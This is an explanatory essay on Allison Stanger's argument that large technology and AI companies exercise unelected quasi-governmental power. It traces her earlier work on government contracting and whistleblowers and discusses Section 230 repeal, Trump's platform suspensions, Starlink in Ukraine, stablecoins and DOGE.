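# Allison Stanger's argument that technology companies hold unelected power over democracy

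## How did studies of outsourcing and whistleblowers lead Stanger to Big Tech?

Allison Stanger is an American political scientist who studies what happens to democratic government when private organisations take over its work. She is Distinguished Endowed Professor at Middlebury College in Vermont, an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, and co-director of GETTING-Plurality, a research network at Harvard University, where she earned her doctorate. She has testified before Congress several times and advised the State Department's Policy Planning Staff under Hillary Clinton. Her books *One Nation Under Contract* (2009), about government outsourcing, and *Whistleblowers* (2019), about insiders who expose official misconduct, led up to her current work on technology companies.

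Stanger now argues that the largest technology companies do much of what governments do, although nobody elected them and the constitution does not bind them. In the abstract for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Science and Democracy Lecture* (2025), she calls them "digital sovereigns". They exercise quasi-governmental power, meaning power that a state normally holds, such as setting the limits of public speech or running essential infrastructure. They lack accountability because the people subject to this power have little ability to learn how the companies use it, contest their decisions, or correct or remove whoever is in charge. By Big Tech, Stanger usually means Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Microsoft. She built the thesis mainly on the record of social media, and how well it fits frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable AI models (Anthropic,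 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example), is a separate question.

Stanger's book setting out this argument, *Who Elected Big Tech?*, has not yet been published. It was under contract with Yale University Press in December 2025, and booksellers now list it for 8 June 2027. Its plan has changed. In an interview with Jules Naudet, *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power* (2022), Stanger described a political history of Amazon, Facebook and Google, told from the perspectives of their leaders and selected rank-and-file employees. In the publisher's description, *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2027) is closer to a constitutional argument, covering the legal origins of platform power and the workings of algorithms and content moderation. For now, readers have to piece the case together from essays, talks and interviews, and from the two books before it.

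### Government by contract

Stanger gave her fullest spoken account of the 2009 book in an October 2010 talk, the Carnegie Council's *One Nation Under Contract* (2010). She told the audience that Lockheed Martin serviced weapons but also sorted mail, cut Social Security cheques, counted people for the census and monitored air traffic. The book concentrates on foreign policy, where the shift to contractors was most dramatic. In 2009 contractors made up 48 percent of the Defense Department's workforce in Iraq and 57 percent in Afghanistan, compared with about 14 percent of the American presence in Vietnam at the height of that war.

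According to the book, federal spending on contracts rose from just over $200 billion in 2000 to about $440 billion in 2007. Stanger broke the growth down by agency in the Harper's interview *One Nation Under Contract* (2011) and gave the budget shares in the Carnegie Council talk.

| Agency | Contract spending, 2000 to 2008 | Share of 2008 budget going out in contracts and grants |
|---|---|---|
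| Department of Defense | $133.2 billion to $391.9 billion | 82% |
| State Department | up 431% | 83% (of requested budget) |
| US Agency for International Development | up 690% | 99% |

The shares in the last column measure how much money left the agencies, not how much of the work of governing was outsourced. They include grants as well as contracts, and Stanger said they were so high because Congress was paying for two wars through emergency appropriations outside the regular budget.

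Stanger attributes the decline in oversight partly to staffing. The executive branch employed as many people in 2008 as in 1963, while the federal budget, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled. The number of officials supervising and auditing contracts shrank as the number of contracts grew. Secrecy also weakened oversight, because companies can treat a contract's terms as proprietary and the main contractor can pass the work to subcontractors whom the public cannot trace. Congress had ordered the government to publish subcontract data by January 2009, but the data were still unpublished nearly two years later. Officials who hoped for a job in industry also had a reason to be lenient with their future employers. The Pentagon acknowledged that $8.2 billion had flowed through contracts into Iraq without proper records, some of it as pallets of cash. Two senior watchdogs told Congress in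 2008 that they knew of nobody who had lost a job or a promotion over the more than 300 reported cases of contracting mistakes or abuse there.

Stanger thinks the worst arrangement is what she calls laissez-faire outsourcing, in which government contracts out the oversight along with the work. Her example is Deepwater, a 25-year programme to modernise the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft that began in 2002. The Coast Guard handed management of the whole project to a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The joint venture chose who would do the work, mostly picking its two parent companies, and evaluated its own performance. Four years in, the Coast Guard had fewer working vessels than at the start, and the projected cost had risen from $17 billion to $24 billion.

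Stanger did not oppose outsourcing itself. "Contractors are not the problem," she said. "The absence of good government is." She told the same audience that, as a former student of Soviet foreign policy, she reacted badly to proposals that just called for more government employees. She also admired some private ventures into foreign policy. When bureaucratic obstacles kept the U.S. government from funding the removal of more than 100 pounds of nuclear material from Belgrade, a nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covered the $5 million cost. Her remedy, "smart-sourcing," was to accept that contractors are central to government and to recruit and train officials who can manage them. She also wanted the government to publish every contract and subcontract online. Her one firm exception was armed contractors who move about in war zones, because she regards soldiering as work that only a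 government may do.

Reviewers in the field mostly agreed. The Cato Institute's *One Nation Under Contract*, a review from a libertarian think tank, praised the chapter in which Stanger rebuts the claim that privatised defence saves money. Its one reservation was that she was too kind to policymakers in calling the militarisation of foreign policy "inadvertent". Stanger's own evidence partly supports that complaint. She argued that the United States could not have fought in Iraq and Afghanistan without either contractors or a draft, and that a draft would have changed the politics of both wars. If so, contracting was useful to the people who chose it, and more auditors would not have made it less tempting.

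### Insiders as a check

The second book grew out of the first. Stanger told NHPR (2019), New Hampshire's public radio network, that contracted government work is hidden by both business confidentiality and classification, so citizens have to trust elites they cannot watch. She wondered what keeps such people honest, which led her to whistleblowers. In a passage from *Whistleblowers* quoted in Scott McLemee's review, Portside's *Whistle-Blowing* (2019), she also says that "hollowed-out government by contract" has made the daily business of government "wholly opaque".

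Stanger's definition of a whistleblower is deliberately narrow. In an article excerpted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Who is a Whistleblower?* (2019), she defines one as an insider who has evidence of illegal or improper conduct and exposes it to the authorities or the press. If the insider works in government, the conduct must be illegal or violate constitutional norms. Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, fits this definition, but Julian Assange of WikiLeaks doesn't because he was never an insider. Motive is irrelevant, so Stanger counts the disclosures of Mark Felt, the FBI official who guided the Washington Post's Watergate reporting, as whistleblowing even though he wanted to damage a rival for the bureau's top job.

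The history starts with Esek Hopkins, commander of the Continental Navy during the Revolutionary War. In 1777 ten of his sailors and officers reported him to Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unpatriotic?* (2019), they had seen him mistreat captured British sailors in ways they regarded as torture. Stanger instead emphasizes his use of public office for private gain. In WhoWhatWhy's podcast interview *Only Whistleblowers Can Save Democracy*, she described a Rhode Islander with ties to the slave trade who took the fleet to the Bahamas for profit when he had orders to fight in Chesapeake Bay. Two of the complainants went to jail in Rhode Island, where Hopkins had powerful friends. On 30 July 1778 Congress resolved that everyone in the service of the United States had a duty to report misconduct "to Congress or other proper authority". It also paid the two men's legal costs and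 ordered the release of the records.

Stanger calls this the world's first whistleblower protection law. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reproduces the resolution's wording, which includes a duty to report but does not mention retaliation, so much of the protection came from Congress paying the bills. Such support did not become routine, and McLemee cites the book's figure that federal whistleblowers were roughly nine times more likely to lose their jobs in 2010 than in 1992. In a review of *Whistleblowers*, Hirsch (2020) says the book is framed by the paradox that Americans praise whistleblowers and then let their careers collapse once news coverage fades.

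In the Cato Unbound debate, Christopher Coyne of George Mason University explained why a democracy with elections and congressional committees still needs whistleblowers. Voters are like an employer who cannot see what the staff are doing. They can't punish misconduct unless they know about it, and finding out takes each voter far more effort than a single vote justifies. Members of Congress are better placed, but they depend on the agencies they supervise for information, and some would rather protect an agency's budget than expose the agency's misconduct. Insiders already have the information that voters and Congress lack, and Stanger wants whistleblowers to fill that gap.

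Edward Snowden is her hardest case, and he connects the two books because he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor. Stanger interviewed him and the people who led the agency at the time of his leaks. She concludes that the agency had good reason to adopt emergency surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, but then quietly made them routine, and that Snowden forced the public debate that should have come first. He "broke the law in order to uphold the rule of law", she told WhoWhatWhy, though she has granted elsewhere that he may have endangered some security practices. She answers the objection that he should have complained internally by saying that the NSA's inspector general at the time later lost the post for retaliating against a whistleblower. This shows that the channel was untrustworthy, but not what would have happened if Snowden had used it.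 The earlier case of Thomas Drake is more direct evidence. Drake took his concerns about NSA surveillance to the inspector general's office, and according to Jesselyn Radack, who campaigned for him, the office gave his name to criminal investigators.

In *Know It All* (2019), her New Yorker review, excerpted by Whistleblower Network News (2019), the historian Jill Lepore argued that an age full of whistleblowers is a symptom of weak democracy, and that treating them as more than a last resort means giving up on institutions. Stanger agrees with much of this, and told WhoWhatWhy that an intelligence service should act as a whistleblower only in an emergency. McLemee doubted that the public would accept leaks from spies as nonpartisan even in an emergency.

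Lepore also objects that *Whistleblowers* sets corporate cases aside at a time when very little separates the public and private sectors. This objection is harder to answer, because that lack of separation was the central argument of Stanger's previous book. She had interviewed corporate whistleblowers but cut hundreds of pages on the private sector from *Whistleblowers*, partly to keep it moving and partly because she saw corporate and national security cases as different in kind.

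### From contractors to platforms

Stanger returned to the private sector when she wrote about technology companies. In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, Stanger (2024) gives several reasons why Big Tech has gained on government. One is that the companies' power is concentrated, while the state's is diffuse because of federalism and "the degree to which government functions have themselves been privatized". That last clause sums up her 2009 book, but it should not be given much weight, since the essay devotes more space to the companies' wealth, expertise and control of computing.

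Stanger also reused an argument about James Madison, a less obvious borrowing that may matter more. Madison argued in Federalist No. 10 that the many factions in a large republic would cancel one another out. In the Harper's interview, Stanger said that government by contract had defeated this safeguard by helping special interests in Washington combine. In the 2024 essay, she argues that the safeguard has failed again, this time because the national public square is privately owned.

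The essay also draws on corporate insiders, whom the 2019 book left out. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents in 2021. Stanger concludes from them that Facebook knew people were using its platform to promote ethnic cleansing in Ethiopia and sex trafficking in Dubai, among other things, and did very little about it.

Anika Collier Navaroli gets much more attention. She joined Twitter in 2019, and on 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, she was the most senior member of the team that wrote its US safety rules. She told the congressional committee investigating the attack that the trouble had been growing for months. In 2020 Trump tweeted that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Her team told Twitter's leaders that this clearly violated the internal rules, and the leaders attached a warning label. After Trump told the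 Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by" in a televised debate, the team drafted a policy against coded incitement. The leaders doubted that Twitter needed one and never authorised the team to delete posts under it.

Navaroli testified that when the attack came, her superiors suddenly told her to "stop the insurrection" and find a reason to suspend Trump's account. She answered that he was only doing what he had done before. She told the committee that any other user would have lost the account long ago. She left the company that March.

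Twitter's executives replied that Navaroli's testimony left out significant steps the company had taken to curb hateful content. By Stanger's account, they disputed its completeness but not its particulars. Some outside evidence also supports the double standard. Twitter suspended a user who reposted Trump's tweets word for word from another account, while Trump kept tweeting. Still, Navaroli was one employee describing decisions that people above her made. Her testimony is good evidence that Twitter applied its rules unevenly, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

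Navaroli took what she knew to Congress, much as the sailors did in 1777, but the outcome was different. Congress could dismiss Hopkins because he worked for it. The January 6 committee had no such power over Twitter, and it left the chapter on social media out of its final report. The public knows the material because somebody leaked it to the Washington Post.

The comparison between contractors and platforms fails here because government delegates power to contractors but usually not to platforms. An agency chooses to buy a contractor's service, writes the terms, pays the bills and can end the contract. Even in Deepwater, where the Coast Guard gave away nearly everything, it could have reversed its decision. Nobody in government asked Twitter to decide what a president could say to 88 million followers, so nobody there could take the job back. The closest thing platforms have to a mandate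 is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields them from most liability for what users post but doesn't assign them any task.

Some of the same companies do sell services to the state, and the 2009 analysis applies to that work. Its remedies, such as publishing contracts and training contract managers better, are of little use where there are no contracts. The book could also hold the government responsible when private guards in a war zone went too far, because the government had sent them. No government delegated authority to Facebook in this way, so if the company owes the public anything like a government's duties, the reason has to be the kind of power it exercises.

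## Why does Stanger say platforms govern, and would repealing Section 230 help?

Stanger says platforms govern because they set the limits of public speech, which she thinks is a job for constitutional law. Her 2024 Daedalus essay begins with the First Amendment, which stops the US government from censoring citizens but doesn't limit what a company removes from its own website. Stanger argues that this mattered less when newspapers and broadcasters carried public debate, because they were legally responsible for what they published and showed everyone the same thing. Social media companies, which took over much of that debate, decide who sees which post and rarely answer in court for what the posts say. Stanger now uses the term "First Amendment mismatch" for this gap between a constitution that restrains government censorship and a public sphere run by private companies.

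Section 230 is the reason platforms rarely answer in court. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, traces the law to lawsuits in the 1990s. Online services that removed any unlawful posts then had to remove all of them, so most stopped removing anything. Section 230 lets a service take down what it finds objectionable without becoming liable for the rest. Someone libelled in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook.

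Advertising gives the companies a reason to use this freedom badly, because they earn more the longer people stay. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024) to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April, Stanger argued that people are most engaged by what enrages them. She also drew on an essay she had published in Wired two months earlier with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which argued that people have to write partly for the algorithm to be heard, because it sets how far each post travels. On this view, a platform has power over speech even when it doesn't delete any posts.

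The unpublished social media chapter of the January 6 committee's report partly supports the point about money. Facebook kept emergency restrictions in place until 29 January 2021, and the next month its growth team "urgently" asked to lift them because they were slowing user growth. But according to the chapter, Facebook also feared that right-wing politicians would accuse it of bias, and for years it shaped its policies to avoid reprisals. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, phoned Trump privately to ask him to tone down his posts. This fits Stanger's argument less well, since a company that bends its rules out of fear of elected politicians is under some political control, even if voters can't see it.

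Stanger also gives three sources of power that go beyond speech. The big five companies are less divided than the government, they run platforms and infrastructure that businesses and officials use every day, and they have the computing power and research money that attract talent. These advantages help explain why the government finds the companies hard to regulate, but very little of this power depends on Section 230. If Congress repealed the law, Amazon would still run its data centres and Apple would still sell phones.

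### Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump

Stanger's most detailed example besides Twitter is Facebook's suspension of Trump. During the attack on the Capitol, Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video after 80 minutes and a second post, in which he called them "great patriots", after eight minutes. It also blocked him for a day. On 7 January 2021 it extended the block "indefinitely".

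Facebook then referred the case to its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders it had created to review its content decisions, funded by an independent trust. The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension* upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length, which Facebook's policies didn't provide for. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. Within a month, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, announced a two-year suspension in *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*.

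| Date | Decision | Who decided | Under what rule | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 January 2021 | Removed two posts and suspended Trump, in the end indefinitely | Facebook | Ban on praising people engaged in violence; no rule for an indefinite penalty | The Oversight Board, once Facebook referred the case |
| 5 May 2021 | Upheld the suspension, rejected the indefinite penalty | Oversight Board | Facebook's own policies, values and human rights commitments | Nobody, as long as Facebook kept its promise to obey |
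| 4 June 2021 | Set a two-year ban, counted from 7 January | Facebook | Protocols it announced the same day | The board, if Facebook referred the case again |
| 9 February 2023 | Restored the account | Meta, as Facebook was now called | Its own test of whether the risk to public safety had receded | The board, if Meta referred the case again |

Stanger goes too far in saying that Facebook never produced the rules the board had demanded and restored the account without justification. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump banned from Facebook's networks for at least two years*, the June 2021 protocols set penalties of between one month and two years for political leaders who break the rules during unrest, and listed what the company would weigh, including the severity of the potential harm. Clegg committed Facebook to carrying out 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. In January 2023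 he published Meta's reasons for lifting the ban, chiefly that the risk had receded enough. The two-year ban had run out a month before Trump returned, but Stanger dates its end to June 2023, which makes the reinstatement look early.

Even with these corrections, her main complaint holds. Facebook wrote the rule after the event, announced it together with the penalty, and later judged for itself whether the danger had passed. The board's ruling was binding only because Facebook had agreed to be bound, and the accompanying recommendations were not binding. No court or elected official took part. Clegg himself wrote that "Facebook shouldn't be making so many decisions about content by ourselves" and called for regulation. Twitter had even less of a process. Its "permanent" ban on Trump lasted until Elon Musk bought the company and reversed it.

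### From a business model to a "sovereign"

Stanger has changed her account of what causes the problem. In the 2022 interview with Naudet, she said the main problem was the advertising model, not the companies' size or monopoly. She argued that the model lets companies profit from foreign manipulation, which sets global profit against American security. She also said that technology had developed faster than the law, leaving a "governance vacuum" that the companies themselves did not want. As evidence, she pointed to Facebook's advertisements calling for reform of Section 230, which ran in outlets that Washington's elite reads.

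In the abstract for her December 2025 lecture, Stanger describes "a constitutional crisis, not merely a regulatory vacuum". She now calls the companies "digital sovereigns" and says Section 230 has given them a system of governance beyond the constitution's safeguards. Her 2024 essay falls between this position and her earlier one. In it she still blames advertising, but her argument also relies on concentrated power and computing resources, which are hard to separate from company size.

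The change affects what would count as a solution. If advertising is the cause, a platform funded by subscriptions would be much less of a threat, but changing the source of revenue wouldn't fix the problem if the trouble is that a private owner decides who may speak. Musk's Twitter is better evidence for the ownership explanation, because his ownership of the company explains two decisions that advertising doesn't. He reinstated Trump, and he began charging $8 a month for verification badges that had been free and that now also made posts more visible. Stanger objects that this sells a louder voice to people who can pay.

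### What Stanger would put in its place

In both the essay and the testimony, Stanger wants Congress to repeal Section 230 outright. Judges could then work out how the old limits on free speech, such as those on defamation and incitement, apply online. She would also build a new public internet on which people own their data and services do not depend on advertising. She suggests requiring that assemblies representing all Americans oversee content moderation, but she gives this idea only one sentence in the essay, so it is unclear who would choose the members or whether a platform would have to obey them.

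In her testimony, Stanger gives two accounts of what repeal would do. She first predicts "an explosion of lawsuits" and welcomes the jobs that more careful moderation would create. Later she says that repeal should come with guidance to prevent such an explosion. The guidance should protect platforms from "gotcha" suits and call for reasonable efforts rather than perfection. But she also tells Congress that repeal only takes deleting twenty-six words, which would not provide any guidance.

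By October 2024 Stanger had revised the proposal. *Sunset and Renew*, which she wrote with Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls repeal on its own "insufficient". It proposes removing Section 230's protection when a company's algorithm amplifies a post, and keeping it for what citizens say directly. In April, Stanger had told Congress that a similar reform was no longer enough because generative AI would automate the damage. The revised proposal is still the better one, because it targets the conduct she objects to and leaves ordinary message boards alone.

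Either version would help only people who have a legal claim. Defamation is unlawful, but most misinformation and most hateful speech are legal in the United States, and ending Section 230 would not let anyone sue over them. Stanger told Congress that after repeal companies "need only uphold the First Amendment", but the amendment does not bind private companies and repeal would not change that, so the mismatch she describes would remain.

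### The costs of repeal

If people can sue a platform for what it leaves up but seldom for what it takes down, the platform has an obvious reason to take down too much. Stanger replies that users could sue for breach of contract when a company censors them for political reasons. But they would struggle to win, because terms of service usually let the company remove posts at its discretion. She also says there must be better places for people outside the mainstream to find each other online than huge platforms where trolls harass them. But those places would mostly be small services, which critics of repeal worry about most.

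Doctorow argues that Section 230 mainly benefits people and small organisations that host their own message boards or servers. The campaigning blog Techdirt roughly estimates that a service can get a case dismissed under Section 230 for $50,000 to $100,000, while a First Amendment defence would probably cost $5 million to $10 million. Even a much smaller difference in cost would force a volunteer-run forum to close.

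Stanger answers in the essay that AI now makes moderation cheap, and that a small service has far less to moderate than a global one. This addresses the cost of moderation but not legal costs. A libel case depends on whether an accusation is true, and a moderator, human or AI, usually cannot tell when the accusation is about a stranger. Stanger and colleagues give a stronger reply in *Sunset and Renew*, where they address Doctorow by name and say that a new law could separate simple hosts from platforms that optimise for engagement. A bare repeal would not make that distinction. It would also expose Mastodon and Bluesky, the decentralised networks that Stanger's testimony presents as alternatives to Facebook, to lawsuits, since their independent hosts rely on Section 230 too.

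Doctorow also reads Facebook's lobbying differently from Stanger, who took it as a sign that the company wanted rules. Doctorow thinks Zuckerberg would welcome repeal because Meta can afford the moderators and lawyers that its smaller rivals cannot. The advertising Stanger cites called for updating the law, so it doesn't show that Facebook wanted repeal, but it is consistent with a large company preferring rules it can afford.

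Some experts who share much of Stanger's diagnosis also rejected repeal. The First Amendment scholars Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone, who edited the Daedalus issue in which her essay appeared, had convened a commission on social media that published its findings in 2022. It agreed that self-regulation was insufficient, but concluded that repeal would favour large platforms and do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve. It instead proposed that a platform keep its immunity only if it joined a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. The body and the agency would notify platforms of hateful content and punish those that failed to act.

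Stanger calls this proposal reasonable but outdated, because no new agency could keep up with the volume of disinformation that generative AI can produce. Her own plan, though, relies on courts, which are slower than agencies and usually act after the harm. Such an agency would have a different problem, since a government body that gets lawful but hateful posts removed comes close to the censorship that the First Amendment forbids.

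### Moderation as protected speech

In July 2024, the Supreme Court complicated Stanger's argument in Moody v. NetChoice. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated curating a feed as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choice of what to print. Stanger says the First Amendment doesn't address corporate censorship. After Moody, it also protects the companies when a state tries to overrule their moderation. That protection would be an obstacle for her representative assemblies if they had legal power to make a platform restore a post.

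Moody is less of an obstacle to ending Section 230, since newspapers have First Amendment rights and still face libel suits. The majority also didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the company's own content standards. Many engagement-driven feeds, which *Sunset and Renew* targets, may come close to that description. In August 2024 a federal appeals court used Moody against a platform in Anderson v. TikTok. It reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, Section 230 doesn't cover them, because it protects companies only from liability for what others say.

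Techdirt draws the opposite conclusion. It regards a recommendation as a site's opinion about what a user wants to see. Because opinions are protected speech, a platform sued over a recommendation "would almost certainly win" on First Amendment grounds. If so, repealing Section 230 would make such cases far more expensive without changing who wins most of them.

### Whether users can simply leave

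Leaving Facebook is easier than leaving a government's jurisdiction, since anyone can close an account. Clegg made this point about Trump, who "is and will remain free to express himself publicly via other means". Trump later posted on his own platform, Truth Social. Stanger's own essay includes evidence that users and markets discipline technology companies. IBM lost its dominance to competitors without government action, and Musk's Twitter had lost more than two thirds of its value by early 2024.

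But Stanger told Congress that nearly half the people on earth have a Meta account. A network is more useful the more people are on it, so anyone who leaves loses contact with those who stay. A former president could take an audience with him, but most people can't. Leaving also doesn't change how the platform affects everyone else. Someone who has never used Facebook still lives with the results of an election that voters argued about there.

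*Policy 101*, by Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard, recommends making it easier for users to leave by requiring platforms to work with one another and to let users take their data and social connections to a competitor. Doctorow thinks Big Tech most fears users leaving in large numbers for smaller services, so he and Stanger are close on this point. The requirement would weaken the companies' hold on public debate more directly than repeal would, without exposing small hosts to lawsuits.

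### Congress and the courts in 2026

Congress has not repealed Section 230. The bill Stanger endorsed in the essay would have ended it on 31 December 2025. According to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Energy and Commerce Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Draft Legislation to Sunset Section 230* (2024), the bill was meant to give Congress 18 months to agree on a replacement. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

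Two successor bills followed in December 2025. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the House bill. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has ten sponsors, five from each party, and would repeal the law two years after enactment. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230 in March 2026, but the Senate bill is still in committee, according to the bill tracker Policy Soup's *Sunset Section 230 Act*. Another tracker, Congress Docket's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, showed no action on the House bill after it was referred to committee. Opponents were still campaigning against a sunset in late November. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

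Children's safety legislation has more momentum. Asked about the Senate bill's chances, Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, turned to the Kids Online Safety Act, which he said had "even stronger bipartisan support", Medill News Service reported. That act would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to minors and would leave Section 230 unchanged. The House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle.

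Courts have moved faster than Congress. MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reported that juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law in March 2026. Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta argues that she was addicted to other people's content, which Section 230 covers, and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. If such verdicts survive, courts can do some of what Stanger wants from repeal while Section 230 is still in force.

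In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in California v. Meta that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 therefore can't appeal immediately and has to keep fighting the suit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that smaller services, unlike Meta, can't afford this. She expects these services to take down users' posts to avoid the expense.

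## How does Stanger extend the argument to AI companies?

Stanger first brought AI into the argument in her 2024 Daedalus essay, where she argued that it would add to the power Big Tech already had. She went further in essays a year later, comparing the companies with the East India Company, which once ruled much of India, and arguing that they were taking over the work of government.

Generative AI models, which produce text or images on request, need enormous computing power and data. Stanger says in the 2024 essay that only the large technology companies have both. She adds that developers can't explain how their models arrive at particular outputs. Nobody understands a large language model the way a mechanic understands a car. AI also automates disinformation, lobbying and persuasion. She argues that if politics is the art of persuasion and a few companies own the best machines for it,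 everyone else will struggle to be heard.

The point about unexplained outputs is new to Stanger's argument. She proposed publishing secret government contracts, which works because somebody knows what they say. But publishing a model wouldn't tell the public why it gave a certain answer if its own developers don't know.

Her claim about concentration is shakier, and the essay includes a counterexample. Meta released its language model LLaMA to a limited group of trusted users, and four days later it was on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download it and run it on a laptop. Stanger treats this as a danger too, because no agency could police so many copies. She could be right about both dangers, since the most capable models need far more computing power than a laptop has, but they need different remedies. Spreading the technology would weaken the companies and also make misuse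 harder to police.

### "The AI Raj"

Stanger's "The AI Raj", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in September 2025, takes its title from British rule in India. Her history, quoted at length in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, starts on 31 December 1600, when Elizabeth I granted the East India Company exclusive rights to trade in the Indian Ocean region. According to Stanger, the charter let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests, and "nothing more". In 1677 it gained the right to mint coins for the crown. By 1765 it controlled tax collection in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, home to roughly 20 million people, and had a private army to enforce payment.

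Stanger thinks AI companies are repeating this in months. Each gain in efficiency becomes the reason to hand over more authority, while nobody keeps track of automation's drawbacks. Oversight is too slow to stop it. A congressional inquiry needs subpoenas, witnesses, testimony and a report, which can take years, but a company can change its software overnight. The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reproduces a passage in which she calls this ability to act faster than an opponent can respond "decision cycle advantage", a term she borrows from intelligence analysts.

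The efficiency mechanism doesn't fit Stanger's own examples very well. The Company took Bengal by force, not by showing that it could run the province better. In her modern example, staff from Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) got into federal payment systems before they had saved anything. Stanger partly concedes this when she writes that "to deliver efficiency, one must first seize control". The contractors in her 2009 book fit better, because the government lost the staff it needed to supervise outside firms as it came to rely on them more.

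### Information, infrastructure and money

Stanger expects private power to grow in three ways, according to a summary of her essay by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she is an associate. Algorithms capture the flow of information, companies use essential infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrency escapes public control. Her examples are Meta, the satellite internet service Starlink and World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

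As StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* summarises it, Stanger's argument about Meta is the same as her earlier one about platforms. Meta's more recent conduct again suggests that it is wary of politicians. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), Zuckerberg repeated Trump's talking points when he announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in January 2025. The piece presents this as submission to Trump.

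Stanger has stronger evidence on infrastructure. Satellites and undersea cables cross borders, so their owners can set terms that no single government can easily regulate. Starlink belongs to Musk's SpaceX, which carried out 95 percent of American orbital launches in 2025 and more than half of launches worldwide, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

In October 2026 SpaceX limited some Starlink services in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds, which made drones harder to control and led them to cancel some missions, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). The United States was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and Musk at first said the US government decided such limits. After full speed returned on 24 October, he wrote instead, "We simply enforced our terms," according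 to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026). He said Starlink's terms of service had never allowed offensive drone strikes. But he maintained that the US government controlled any changes to Starshield, the military version on which Ukraine's drone operations depend, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026).

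If Musk's second account is right, a company changed what an army could do in the middle of a war by enforcing a commercial contract, and Ukraine's elected government could protest but not overrule it. If his first account is right, the US government made the decision and SpaceX only carried it out. For more than a week, the Ukrainians could not be sure who had made the decision. Accountability failed in either case, because people can't contest a decision without knowing who made it.

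The money route concerns stablecoins, digital currencies that their issuers back with other assets such as dollars. Farrell and Davies point out in *Crypto is a threat to the US Financial System* that Trump and his sons created one, USD1, through World Liberty Financial. Stanger objects that the GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law, favours these currencies and exempts key political figures from conflict-of-interest restrictions. The law professor Hilary Allen (2025) adds in *America's Crypto Apocalypse* that the act makes financial crises more likely and raises the chances that the government will have to bail out technology platforms.

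These are serious objections, but "unelected" is an odd way to describe the problem. Congress passed the law, and the president's family has the stablecoin. This looks more like an elected official profiting from public office, which Stanger condemned in her history of whistleblowing.

The routes could also reinforce one another. The British politician Tom Tugendhat has similarly argued that satellite internet lets platforms bypass the networks a national regulator controls, and that stablecoins let people move money without their central bank. Very little of this depends on AI, though. Stanger writes about "AI companies", but her main examples are a social media company, a satellite network and a cryptocurrency business. Meta does develop AI models, but the power Stanger attributes to it comes from deciding what billions of people see.

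### What Stanger predicted about DOGE

DOGE is Stanger's most direct example of a technology owner inside government. She wrote about it in *Efficiency − or empire?* in February 2025, within weeks of its launch. She explains that Trump created DOGE on the first day of his second term by renaming a White House office, the U.S. Digital Service, and put Musk in charge as a "special government employee".

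Some of the essay repeats news reports from the time. DOGE staff could reportedly see bank details, Social Security numbers and tax documents in the government's payment system, and could alter its software and records. Several outlets said the staff had already changed programs so that it was easier to block payments and hide the evidence. The administration had also fired at least a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who might have investigated.

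The rest of Stanger's argument is speculative, though she wrote "This isn't speculation" about the audits, budget cuts and favours she predicted. She warned that Musk could weaken the agencies that regulated his companies, including the road safety agency that had investigated Tesla's Autopilot. She said his critics might face unexpected audits and his allies might get favoured access to contracts. She also argued that feeding the government's data into Grok, his company xAI's AI model, would give him an unparalleled ability to predict economic shifts and model how people vote. She saw signs of a coordinated plan to move control of American money into private hands, partly because DOGE shared its name with the cryptocurrency Dogecoin.

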